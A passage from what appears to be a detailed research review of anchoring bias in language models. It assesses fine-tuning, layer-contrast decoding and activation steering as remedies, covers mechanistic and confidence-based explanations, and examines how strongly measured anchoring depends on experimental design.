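Qwen3-8B, the only configuration that did not reason, has by far the highest index for random numbers. But it is also the smallest model and knew the fewest answers, so the other five configurations' lower indexes may not be due to reasoning. Huang and colleagues' panel has the same problem. Qwen3-8B's index also has the very wide interval described earlier.

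### When the model already knows the answer

The "already known" column comes from a check that Jhang ran before the main experiment. Each configuration answered ten development questions without an anchor, giving 20 estimates, and Jhang counted those that showed prior knowledge of the true value. GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings had too many such estimates, so they have no formal anchoring tests.

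Reasoning models tend to be newer and larger than the models they are compared with, so they can recall more of the answers. This matters a great deal for the comparison, because a low anchoring index that comes from recall may not carry over to a question about next year's sales, where there is nothing to recall. SynAnchors used obscure facts to avoid this problem. Jhang took most of the questions from SynAnchors, and the newest models could still recall most of the answers in the preliminary check.

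The screening is a sensible but coarse precaution. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed with 14 known answers out of 20 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed with 16, so of the two, only Claude's result counts as a formal test. That test found no significant pull from random numbers, and the top of its interval, 0.098, is just below the 0.10 that Jhang had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. But Claude knew 70% of the answers, so this is only slightly better evidence of resistance than GPT-6.1 Sol's result. The formal test for gpt-oss-120b also found no significant pull, but its interval runs from −0.944 to 0.978, so it is compatible with almost any amount of anchoring.

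The results with "reliable" numbers help show that recall isn't the whole explanation. If GPT-6.1 Sol knew 80% of the answers in the main set and stuck to them, the source could have moved its answers on only the remaining 20% of questions. The average index could then not exceed 0.2, provided no answer moved further than the anchors did. The actual index was 0.429, so GPT-6.1 Sol must have been open to persuasion on a fair number of questions, and on those questions the same number had no visible effect when it came from a random-number generator. The same argument applies to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had an index of 0.490 when at most 0.3 was expected. The argument assumes that the ten preliminary questions are representative of the 50 in the main set, which is a strong assumption with so few questions.

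This is probably the best evidence that some recent reasoning models can distinguish a useless number from a useful one. It doesn't show that reasoning training gave them this ability, because Jhang did not test versions of GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning. A cleaner experiment would measure the index with reasoning on and off, using only questions that the model gets wrong without an anchor.

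### Fine-tuning against anchoring

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* notes that susceptibility to anchoring depends partly on post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Training designed specifically to reduce anchoring might therefore have a larger effect than ordinary post-training.

Huang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a method they call adversarial fine-tuning. They trained each model on its own unbiased conversations about SynAnchors questions, so that it would learn to answer as it does when an anchor has not swayed it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model frozen and trains a small addition to it. For a matrix of weights *W*, the adapted matrix is:

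> *W*′ = *W* + (α ÷ *r*) × *BA*

Here *B* and *A* are thin matrices, *r* (the rank) is the width they share, and α scales the addition. Huang and colleagues used a rank of 64 and an α of 128, which doubled the trained addition. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead, or 3% as many.

The gains were small. Llama's share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 33.3%, and Qwen's from 40.0% to 37.0%. On the two-step questions, the anchored share stayed the same in both models, while the average index stayed at 0.394 in Llama and went from 0.463 to 0.464 in Qwen.

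All of the improvement came from the one-step questions, and for Llama it may not be an improvement. Llama's percentages correspond to 11 anchored questions out of 38 before training and nine out of 36 after, so two anchored questions may have stopped producing enough usable answers to be counted. Qwen's anchored questions fell from 14 to 11 out of 40, but its average R-Error got slightly worse.

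These totals probably understate the effect on new questions, because Huang and colleagues retested only the questions they had not used for training. The published figures combine those new results with the original results for the training questions. If half the questions were used for training, for example, Qwen's drop of three questions came from the 50 that it answered again, which would be six percentage points instead of three. This would still be a modest gain, and a few borderline questions could produce it.

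The training set was also tiny, with fewer than 100 questions. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a much better result for a related bias, overreaction in numerical forecasts. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, but with about 30,000 examples. Afterwards, the measure of overreaction was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with estimates between −0.073 and −0.027. In a second test, the model predicted share returns from past returns, with company names and dates removed so that it could not rely on memorized outcomes. Before training it tended to predict that recent trends would continue, but afterwards it predicted that recent winners would fall back, which matched the pattern in the data.

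This suggests that fine-tuning can change how much weight a model gives to a number in its prompt. It is less clear whether it would reduce anchoring. Past returns are real evidence, and the model can learn from the training data how much weight to give them. An irrelevant number should get no weight, but it can appear in any context, such as a drawer of socks or a price mentioned in passing. A model trained on thousands of slot machines might learn to ignore only numbers from slot machines. A convincing test would train a model on some kinds of anchors, measure the index on others, and check that the model still uses informative numbers.

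### Contrasting early and late layers

Another method leaves the weights alone and changes how the model chooses its words. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and normally only the last layer's output determines the next token. It is also possible to read off what an earlier layer would have predicted. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers), a method that other researchers developed to make models more factual, favours tokens that have become more likely between the early layer and the last one:

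> score of a token = log(probability at the last layer) − log(probability at an early layer)

DoLa could reduce anchoring if the anchor's pull shows up in the early layers and knowledge about the question comes in later. If "2" is already a likely first digit in an early layer because the prompt mentioned 2500 fjords, and it becomes no more likely afterwards, DoLa gives it a lower score than a digit that only the later layers support. Huang and colleagues had some evidence that anchors act in the early layers, so DoLa was a natural method to try.

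They ran it in two versions, one using a lower group of early layers for the contrast and the other a higher group.

| Model and method | Two-step: average index | Two-step: anchored | One-step: anchored | All questions: anchored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, no technique | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama, DoLa low | 0.369 | 36.7% | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama, DoLa high | 0.377 | 38.3% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
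| Qwen, no technique | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen, DoLa low | 0.420 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen, DoLa high | 0.393 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% |

DoLa lowered the average index on two-step questions in both models, especially Qwen, but hardly changed how many questions counted as anchored. On one-step questions, Llama had 14 anchored questions out of 36 with DoLa, compared with 11 out of 38 without it, and the average R-Error rose in both models.

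On the one-step questions, the low and high versions of DoLa have the same anchored share and the same R-Error, to the last published digit, in each model. That would be surprising if Huang and colleagues had sampled 100 fresh answers per question for each version. The two versions may have been the same setting in practice, or one set of results may have been copied into both rows. Either way, the one-step questions provide only one test of DoLa per model.

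Subtracting the early layer's prediction also removes whatever else that layer contributed, including useful parts. This may be why DoLa didn't help on the one-step questions, though the results don't show whether it is.

### Steering the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity can also be changed directly while it writes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried this on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. (They are a different group from the makers of SynAnchors.) The method, activation steering, starts from the long list of numbers, or activations, that a model computes at each layer as it reads. The researchers averaged these activations over many prompts that encourage a bias and over matching prompts that discourage it. The difference between the two averages is a vector *v*, which is meant to represent the bias. During use they subtract it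 from the activations *h* at one layer:

> *h*′ = *h* − α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push. The researchers tried 31 strengths at three different layers for each model.

For the "Judgment" group of biases, which includes anchoring, steering cut the share of biased answers by 27.9%, averaged over the two models. Adding a debiasing instruction to the prompt had lowered accuracy on this group by 4.4%. Steering looks promising by comparison, but there are several reasons to doubt that it reduced anchoring much.

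First, the result combines anchoring with other biases, including base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is), sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. The questions come from a benchmark of 30,000 tests by Simon Malberg and colleagues, which Kraishan also used. In Kraishan's data, anchoring moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's, but escalation of commitment, a close relative of the sunk-cost bias, moved them in the opposite direction in all seven models. An average across such different biases can improve without any change in anchoring.

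The vector isn't specific to numbers either. In an early version of the experiment, a simple classifier was more than 99% accurate at telling from the activations which prompts were meant to be biased, but only because the other prompts contained an extra instruction. Huang, Zhang and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the prompts so that both kinds contained guidance. In the Judgment group, one kind now includes advice that earlier examples of similar situations are usually a reliable guide, and the other includes advice that they aren't. Neither mentions a number to ignore, so the vector may represent a general attitude towards rules of thumb, or just the difference between two pieces of advice.

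The strongest evidence against the method is that, in the researchers' own checks, pushing the activations in a random direction also reduced the bias score, and the learned vector did only 1.6% better. A vector made for one group of biases also worked about as well on the other groups as on its own. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the model, not from removing anything specific to a bias. A strong enough push might weaken the effect of everything the model has just read, including the sentence meant to mislead it.

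The side effects in Qwen fit that explanation. Its best setting for this group was the strongest push available, applied at the first layer, and it lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other benchmarks by 19.0 percentage points. Llama's average fell by less than one point, so disturbance can't fully explain its result. The reported reduction may also be inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 93 combinations of settings using 100 questions per group. If they measured the reduction on those same questions, some of it is luck.

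Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers, so only the developer could apply it to the models most people use.

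## Why does reasoning often leave the shift in place?

Reasoning probably leaves the shift in place because the anchor has already affected the model's estimate when the reasoning starts, and the reasoning then draws on the same prompt. The model may also be unsure of its own estimate, treat the anchor as evidence, or spend much of its reasoning on irrelevant details. Several of these causes can occur together, and they favour different remedies. If the anchor affects the estimate before the reasoning starts, the surest remedy is to remove it from the prompt, but a model that is merely unsure would gain more from better information.

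### Where in the model the number acts

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers in which an anchor matters. The method damages part of the input and then repairs it at one point at a time, in three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, anchor included, and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to chosen tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", or the subject of the question.
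3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but they put back the clean activation for one token at one layer.

If the repair brings the model's prediction back towards the original, that activation mattered. The measure is:

> effect of the repair = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

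Huang and colleagues ran this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six two-step and four one-step questions that had all counted as anchored. On the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the attention modules, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, but only before the middle layers. The model's own first reply of "Higher" or "Lower" barely mattered. On the one-step questions, the irrelevant number had some effect, though less than the subject of the question did, and rarely in the later layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and that reasoning may dilute it.

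The anchor may still influence the answer even if repairing its activation only helps in early layers. The repair can only work while later layers still read from the anchor's position. Once attention has copied the information to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, a repair at the original position has no effect. The early-layer effects therefore show that the model picks up the number early, but not that its influence fades.

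Early layers also run throughout written reasoning, not just at its start. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs through all its layers 1,000 times, and each time it can read the anchor again. Huang and colleagues patched only the prediction of a bare number, so their experiment doesn't show what happens during written reasoning. It also covers only ten questions and one model, with no comparison set of questions on which the model resisted the anchor.

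*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traces the anchor's effect through four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice items with nine numerical options. The anchor appeared in a sentence about a slot machine, and the control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. They measured the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the option that matched the anchor. The anchor reduced this difference in all four models.

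The researchers then looked for a circuit, a small set of components or connections that accounts for the behaviour. They ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the score difference, kept the top-ranked ones at their unanchored values, and let everything else take its anchored value. If the circuit is right, the score difference returns to its unanchored level. On a summary scale where 1 is full recovery at every circuit size, the best method for ranking connections scored between 0.915 and 0.971, while ranking whole components scored between 0.361 and 0.714. So there is probably no single biased component that a developer could switch off.

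The circuits lay mostly in the earlier layers in Llama, which agrees with the patching result for a model of the same family, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. If anchoring were easier to remove when it acts in early layers, DoLa, which subtracts an early layer's predictions, should have helped Llama more than Qwen, but it helped Qwen more on Huang and colleagues' two-step questions. The question formats differ, so this is only a hint against designing remedies around early layers.

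Within a model, high and low anchors mostly act through the same connections. About two-thirds of the strongest 5% of connections were the same for both, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other, so a single intervention might cover both. Instruction tuning made a bigger difference to which connections mattered. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 0.917 of the score difference, but only 0.291 when the researchers picked the connections using the instruction-tuned version. A developer who builds a fix before post-training would need to check it again afterwards.

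All of this happens without written reasoning, as does the shift in a third study. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) scored every answer from 0% to 100% on variations of the wheel-of-fortune question in six small models, the oldest of which was GPT-2. Moving the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the expected answer by 7.17 percentage points in the median model, an index of about 0.13. Tversky and Kahneman's participants shifted by 20 points, an index of 0.36.

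Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. Banzhaf attribution, the method used, adds the anchor to every combination of the other three parts of the prompt and averages the change in the answer's log-probability. This contribution did not always follow the shift. In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor often raised the expected answer but contributed less to the probabilities. This may be because the published contribution is an average over all 101 answers. It measures whether the anchor makes numerical answers more likely in general, while the shift depends on which answers become more likely.

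### A first guess that survives the reasoning

Reasoning models seem to form a guess before they reason, and the guess seems to keep affecting them. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) elicited this guess by closing the model's reasoning block before it had written anything, forcing it to answer immediately. They collected 64 of these answers per question and compared them with the model's answer after normal reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The tasks were counting letters in words, logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

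For each task, Dang and colleagues split the questions in half by how far the first guess was from the final answer. Reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. Harder questions could cause both a bad guess and long reasoning, but the models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer whatever the gap. The extra tokens came afterwards, as the models expressed doubt about that answer and rechecked it.

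In another experiment, the question was deleted from the 14-billion-parameter model's context as soon as its reasoning reached a first answer, so the model had to continue from what it had already written.

| Task | Accuracy, question kept | Accuracy, question deleted | Cut in reasoning after the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter counting, English | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 73.4% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
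| Logic puzzles | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34.3% |

Much of the rechecking disappeared and accuracy held up, so the question itself was prompting the doubt. Attention measurements support this, since the model's attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level when it began to reconsider.

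None of these prompts contained a planted anchor, and Dang and colleagues measured the length of the reasoning, not a shift in the answers, so the link to anchoring is an inference. An anchor in the question presumably moves the first guess, and the model reads the anchor again each time it returns to the question.

The same experiments show how well reasoning can override a first guess. DeepSeek-R1 got 3.3% of the AIME 2024 problems right without reasoning and 76.7% with it. But a first guess may matter more when a model estimates how much plastic packaging British homes throw away, because it can't derive the answer as it can for a mathematics problem. A first guess can change answers even in a counting task. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on false statements about particular letter counts, and its accuracy on those questions was 83.4%, compared with 89.5%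 when the false statements were about other questions.

If persistent first guesses are the main problem, asking for longer or shorter reasoning should do little. Dang and colleagues shortened the reasoning with four existing methods, but questions with a large gap still took 26.7% to 46.3% longer than those with a small gap, compared with 31.5% with no intervention. Deleting the question reduced the difference to 15.2%. The equivalent for anchoring would be to have the model write down the relevant facts and criteria, without the anchor, then estimate from those notes in a new conversation that omits the original prompt. Huang and colleagues' Anti-DP prompt also made the model write criteria first, but the anchor stayed in the context, which may be part of why it only partly worked.

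### Reasoning built from the anchor

Reasoning can also fail because the anchor affects which facts it draws on. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed this explanation for people in 1997. Their theory, selective accessibility, holds that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, as in the earlier example of German car prices. On this view, even someone who thinks carefully ends up near the anchor, because the evidence they are considering is already distorted.

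Chain-of-thought prompting would have the same problem. If a model has just compared the number of Norwegian fjords with 2500, the considerations it writes down may be those that make 2500 sound plausible, and writing more would add more of them. Huang and colleagues treat the theory as a partial analogy for language models because the theory describes how people retrieve memories.

Huang and colleagues had another model read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the SynAnchors questions and flag explicit mentions of anchor information. The reasoning tended to contain fewer mentions on questions where DeepSeek-R1 was less anchored. They take this to mean that other information gradually dilutes the anchor.

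That is a correlation, and it has at least two other explanations. A model that doesn't know the answer has little to write about except the anchor and would also be easier to move, so uncertainty could produce both the mentions and the shift. A mention can also be a dismissal, as when a model writes that the slot machine has nothing to do with pelicans. The anchored group was small, at 25 of 100 questions, and its labels depend on the cut-offs described earlier. A stronger test would delete the sentences that mention the anchor from the reasoning, let the model continue, and check whether the answer moves.

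Counting mentions also works only if the written reasoning shows what affected the answer, and it often doesn't. Dang and colleagues summarise earlier research on this problem. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often write explanations for an answer they have already selected. Paul and colleagues (2024) found that interfering with sentences in the reasoning typically has little effect on the final answer. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reported that models justify biased answers after the fact even when the prompt isn't designed to mislead them.

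An anchor can move a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Reading the explanation is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a forecast influenced the model, and it is better to compare answers given with and without the forecast. A model told to review its reasoning may also miss the influence if the text never mentions the number.

If selective accessibility describes models well, the remedy is to change which considerations the model gathers, so asking for reasons against the anchor should work better than asking for more care. The results so far fit this prediction but don't confirm it. "Think carefully" did almost nothing on the two-step questions, whereas Anti-DP, which asks for independent criteria, lowered the index. Counter-arguments also shrank the shift among Mussweiler and colleagues' car experts.

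### What extra effort does for people

Tversky and Kahneman instead suggested that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. If that were right, anything that prolonged the adjustment should reduce the shift, and by analogy so should longer reasoning in a model.

Prolonging adjustment has not reliably reduced anchoring in people. Huang and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich for the finding that incentives and warnings do not reliably reduce anchoring. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (December 2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested a formal version of the insufficient adjustment model, which predicts that people with less time to adjust will give estimates closer to the anchor. Four studies with 898 participants in total did not confirm this prediction.

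The test is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Two of the four studies used a visual scale or a choice between two options so that people could answer faster, and the anchoring effect vanished in both. Those two studies therefore provide little evidence about whether time changes anchoring. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the model, but they still think some kind of adjustment theory is the most promising direction for research.

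Selective accessibility also faces contrary evidence. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Adam Harris and colleagues report failures to replicate one of the theory's key results, and a paper Štěpán Bahník posted in 2021, *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*. Psychologists therefore have no settled account of anchoring in people that researchers could apply to models.

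The practical parallel between people and models is better supported than the theories are. Extra time did not reliably weaken the anchor for people in Röseler and colleagues' studies, nor did extra tokens for models in Kraishan's. But a person given more time may simply wait, while a model given more tokens has to write something, and its answer then depends partly on what it wrote.

### When the model is unsure

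A model's confidence in its estimate predicts how far an anchor will move that estimate. Owusu and Feldman tested this with 50 factual questions on six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a version of each family that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The anchored versions of the question began with a slot machine that had stopped on 64 or 79, and the nine possible answers ranged from 64 to 79.

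The models wrote nothing. Owusu and Feldman computed the probability that each model gave to each of the nine answers, with and without the slot machine. Confidence was the highest probability that the model gave to any answer in the version without the anchor. They measured the anchor's effect by the total variation distance:

> distance = ½ × the sum over all nine answers of |probability without the anchor − probability with it|

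A distance of 0 means the probabilities didn't change, and 1 means that the model moved all of its probability to other answers.

Across all 600 observations, each one-standard-deviation increase in confidence was associated with a 0.037 decrease in distance (p = 0.001). After controlling for confidence, accuracy had no detectable association with distance (p = 0.48). For each model, the second column of the table gives the change in distance per standard deviation of confidence, and the third gives how much further high anchors moved the model than low ones.

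| Model | Effect of confidence | Extra effect of a high anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, base | −0.055 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, base | −0.023 (not significant) | 0.046 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 0.035 (not significant) |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 0.128 |
| Llama, trained on DeepSeek-R1 | −0.066 | 0.023 (not significant) |
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1 | −0.017 | 0.025 |

The main findings held when Owusu and Feldman repeated the analysis with 99 questions.

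Part of the link between confidence and resistance may be arithmetic. Suppose there are two possible answers and the anchor adds 1 to the logit of one of them. A model that starts at 50% for each moves to 73% and 27%, a distance of 0.23. A model that starts at 95% for the other answer moves to about 87%, a distance of 0.08. The same change in the logit therefore shifts the confident model's probabilities much less. This would also explain why being right doesn't affect resistance, since the arithmetic is the same whether the favoured answer is true or false.

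The distance reflects changes in any direction, so Owusu and Feldman checked separately whether answers moved towards the anchors. In the base models, they did at least 92% of the time. In the instruction-tuned models, answers moved towards high anchors 78% to 86% of the time, but towards low anchors only 50% to 64% of the time, which is close to chance. Some of what looks like anchoring to low numbers in those models may therefore be general instability.

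High anchors don't always have a larger effect than low ones, either. In the circuit study, they did in three of the four models, but in the instruction-tuned Llama the low anchor moved the expected answer by 6.3% of the range of options and the high anchor moved it by 2.3%.

On this account, reasoning should help when it makes a model more confident in its own estimate, and fail when the model ends as uncertain as it began. Owusu and Feldman's results can't test this, because even the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave their probabilities without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues' results are discouraging, since adding background facts raised the share of anchored one-step questions in both models. A fact such as the number of British households may help a model calculate without making it more confident in the result.

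Owusu and Feldman suggest using confidence to flag judgments that an anchor could easily sway. That works if a user can see the model's probabilities, or ask the question many times without the anchor and look at how much the answers vary. But a user who can do that already has the unanchored answer and can use it. Flagging would be more useful to a company that wants to know which types of question need this treatment.

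### When the number counts as evidence

Some of what looks like failed reasoning may be reasoning that worked. If a prompt offers an expert's forecast, a careful judge should move towards it, and statistics gives the size of the move. Suppose that the model's own estimate has a typical error of σₑ and the expert's has a typical error of σₐ, and that the errors are independent. The best weight on the expert's number is then:

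> *w* = σₑ² ÷ (σₑ² + σₐ²)

This *w* is the same as in the mixing picture, so it is also an ideal judge's anchoring index. If the model's own forecast for Ottawa is typically off by 6°F and the expert's by 3°F, *w* is 36 ÷ 45, or 0.8. If reasoning made the model's own forecast as accurate as the expert's, *w* would fall to 0.5. If reasoning left that forecast unchanged but led the model to conclude that the expert is typically off by only 2°F, *w* would rise to 0.9. An ideal judge's index can therefore go up or down after reasoning, so the rise in GPT-4o's shift under chain-of-thought prompting is not by itself a sign of error.

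For a number from a slot machine, σₐ is in effect infinite, so the weight should be zero however unsure the model is. In Jhang's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to this pattern, following "reliable" numbers but not random ones. But slot-machine results moved Owusu and Feldman's small models, and more so when the models were unsure, as if the number were weak evidence.

If this account is right, telling the model where a number came from should work better than asking it to think harder. If the prompt disclosed that the Ottawa "prediction" was last week's temperature plus 8 degrees, a model that was weighing evidence would discard it. A model that still followed the prediction would be anchoring in the stricter sense. Running the prompt with and without the disclosure, and with reasoning on and off, would separate reasonable trust from bias, which the expert-prediction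 questions can't do.

### When longer reasoning dwells on the wrong details

More reasoning can make a model more sensitive to irrelevant material. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning grows longer. In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In one version the statements contain numbers, such as probabilities, and in the other they are pieces of Python code.

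The researchers lengthened the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled condition, they requested a particular amount. In the natural condition, they let the model decide, collected five answers per question and ranked them by length. The results differed by model:

| Model | Numerical statements | Python code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% |
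| DeepSeek-R1 | Fell from 70% to 30% with five statements, in the natural condition only | No significant change |
| OpenAI o3 | Roughly stable, with a weak decline in the natural condition | Rose in the controlled condition |

The natural condition can't show on its own that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. DeepSeek-R1 declined steeply only in that condition, while Claude Opus 4 also declined in the controlled condition, so the evidence that longer reasoning did harm is stronger for Claude. OpenAI's o3 also tended to write less on the numerical version, which may account for some of its stability.

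Gema and colleagues found reasoning traces in which models got distracted, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distraction. The models seemed to try to use all the information in the prompt, which would hurt their answers when a question opens with an irrelevant number, such as 939 socks in a drawer.

These counting tasks have known answers and are scored on accuracy, so a wrong answer need not be near any number in the prompt. The decline also does not occur on every task. The same researchers found that models stayed highly accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added.

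Another task is closer to an anchored estimate, because the models predicted students' grades from several features, some of them misleading. With longer reasoning, the models shifted from sensible starting assumptions to plausible but wrong features. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The equivalent for anchoring would be to show the model several earlier estimates in which the irrelevant number had no relation to the answer.

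*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 11 existing tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The researchers added irrelevant documents, irrelevant chat histories or deliberately misleading passages to each prompt. Irrelevant documents alone lowered the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.8 to 70.8 and that of gpt-oss-120b from 72.0 to 61.1. The typical loss is smaller than the 80% maximum the paper reports, which is based on a harmonic mean that a single very low score can drag down. With distractors present, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, and the models paid disproportionate attention to the distracting text, especially when they answered wrongly.

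Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by training a small model, Qwen3-4B. With irrelevant documents in the prompt, its average score was 35.7. With a prompting remedy, it was 34.8, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised it to 38.1. They then added a reward for picking out the helpful information during the reasoning. The published average for this version is 55.5, but the 11 scores it summarizes have a harmonic mean of about 44.7. Even using the lower figure, this version improved more than the others.

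## How far do the results depend on the way anchoring is tested?

The results depend heavily on the test. In one 2026 demonstration, defensible versions of the same experiment gave anchoring indices from below 0 to above 1. A technique can also lower the index by making a model ignore useful evidence, and it will seem to work unless the test also measures error. Most published comparisons have other weaknesses, but some of their findings hold up after accounting for these.

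### One experiment, 2,430 versions

Michelle Vaccaro ran the demonstration for *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting any data. To show why it matters, Vaccaro combined six choices that every anchoring experiment has to make:

| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
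| System prompt (standing instructions) | A human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Anchor distance | High, medium or low |
| Delivery of the anchor | Comparison question, embedded, or incidental |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
| Outliers | Kept or removed |

Each of the 2,430 combinations produced one index. Some indices were negative, meaning that answers moved away from the anchor, and some exceeded 1, whereas the typical human range in Vaccaro's comparison is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore choose a defensible set-up and report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. Even a finding of the effect in three models from different families could have been selected from many conflicting results.

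Vaccaro does not rank the six choices by how much they moved the index, but anchor distance is a likely contributor because the index divides the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers by the distance between the anchors. If chance alone changes that gap by 5 units, the index changes by 0.05 when the anchors are 100 units apart and by 0.5 when they are 10 units apart.

The range also overstates how much a typical published average would vary, because each combination uses a single question, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged over dozens. The 2,430 indices presumably come from 1,215 sets of answers, each analyzed under both options for the outlier rule. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

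None of the combinations included a technique for reducing anchoring. Comparing results with and without a technique in the same set-up removes some of this variation, but choosing the set-up after seeing the results can still make a useless technique look good. If researchers pick the questions with the largest shifts, some of those shifts will be large by luck and will shrink when the questions are run again, even if the technique has no effect. Lou and Sun tested their prompts on the 12 questions where anchoring was strongest. Any such luck would have made the prompts look better, so it cannot explain why they failed.

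### What counts as success

Testing for a statistically significant shift, as Lou and Sun did, is a reasonable way to detect anchoring but a poor way to judge techniques for reducing it. Models often give nearly the same answer every time, so even a very small shift is statistically significant, and a technique passes only if it removes almost all of the shift.

Huang and colleagues add a cut-off of 0.4, which can change whether a technique appears to work. If a technique lowered every index from 0.45 to 0.35, it would eliminate anchoring under their rule but could have no effect under Lou and Sun's.

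### How the prompt presents the number

SynAnchors always presents plausible anchors in the two-step format and irrelevant anchors in the one-step format. Anti-DP reduced anchoring on two-step questions but not on one-step questions, so the cause could have been either the format or the kind of anchor. AnchorBench, a benchmark Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, is designed to separate the two. Jhang describes it as distinguishing plausible from irrelevant anchors across several prompt pathways, the routes by which a number can enter a prompt. Running Anti-DP on such a benchmark would show which explanation is right.

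The size of the shift can depend on how the anchor is worded. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) put the same anchors in prompts to three image-scoring models, using four wordings. Every combination of model, wording and anchor shifted the scores significantly, but by different amounts. With a wording labelled "mismatch", Qwen3-VL-4B copied an anchor of 8 completely, which raised its average score by 1.76 points. A wording that appealed to other people's opinions generally had the weakest effect. A technique tested against only one wording might therefore do better or worse against the others.

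The system prompt also affects the results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a single sentence giving gpt-oss-120b a disagreeable personality mildly reduced its anchoring and reversed the direction of its framing bias, the tendency to answer differently when the same facts are worded differently.

### When a smaller shift means a worse answer

The anchoring index rewards a model for ignoring numbers, and some numbers are worth using. In the mixing picture, the weight *w* on an expert's forecast also determines how accurate the combined answer is. If the model's errors (σₑ) and the expert's (σₐ) are again independent, and both average zero, then:

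> average squared error = (1 − *w*)²σₑ² + *w*²σₐ²

With the earlier figures of 6°F for the model and 3°F for the expert, the typical error of the combined forecast (the square root of the average squared error) is:

| Weight on the expert (also the index) | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0°F |
| 0.4 | 3.8°F |
| 0.8 | 2.7°F |
| 1 | 3.0°F |

A technique that cut the anchoring index from 0.8 to 0.4 would appear to halve the bias, but it would make the forecasts about 40% less accurate. Eliminating the shift would more than double the error. If the anchor were a random number, such as one from a slot machine, the technique that halved the index would be an unqualified improvement.

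The gap between the indices for "reliable" and random numbers, which Jhang calls selectivity, addresses part of this. On the averages given earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores about 0.47 and GPT-6.1 Sol about 0.46, while Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort scores about −0.03 because it followed neither kind of number. The three look equally good on the random-number index alone.

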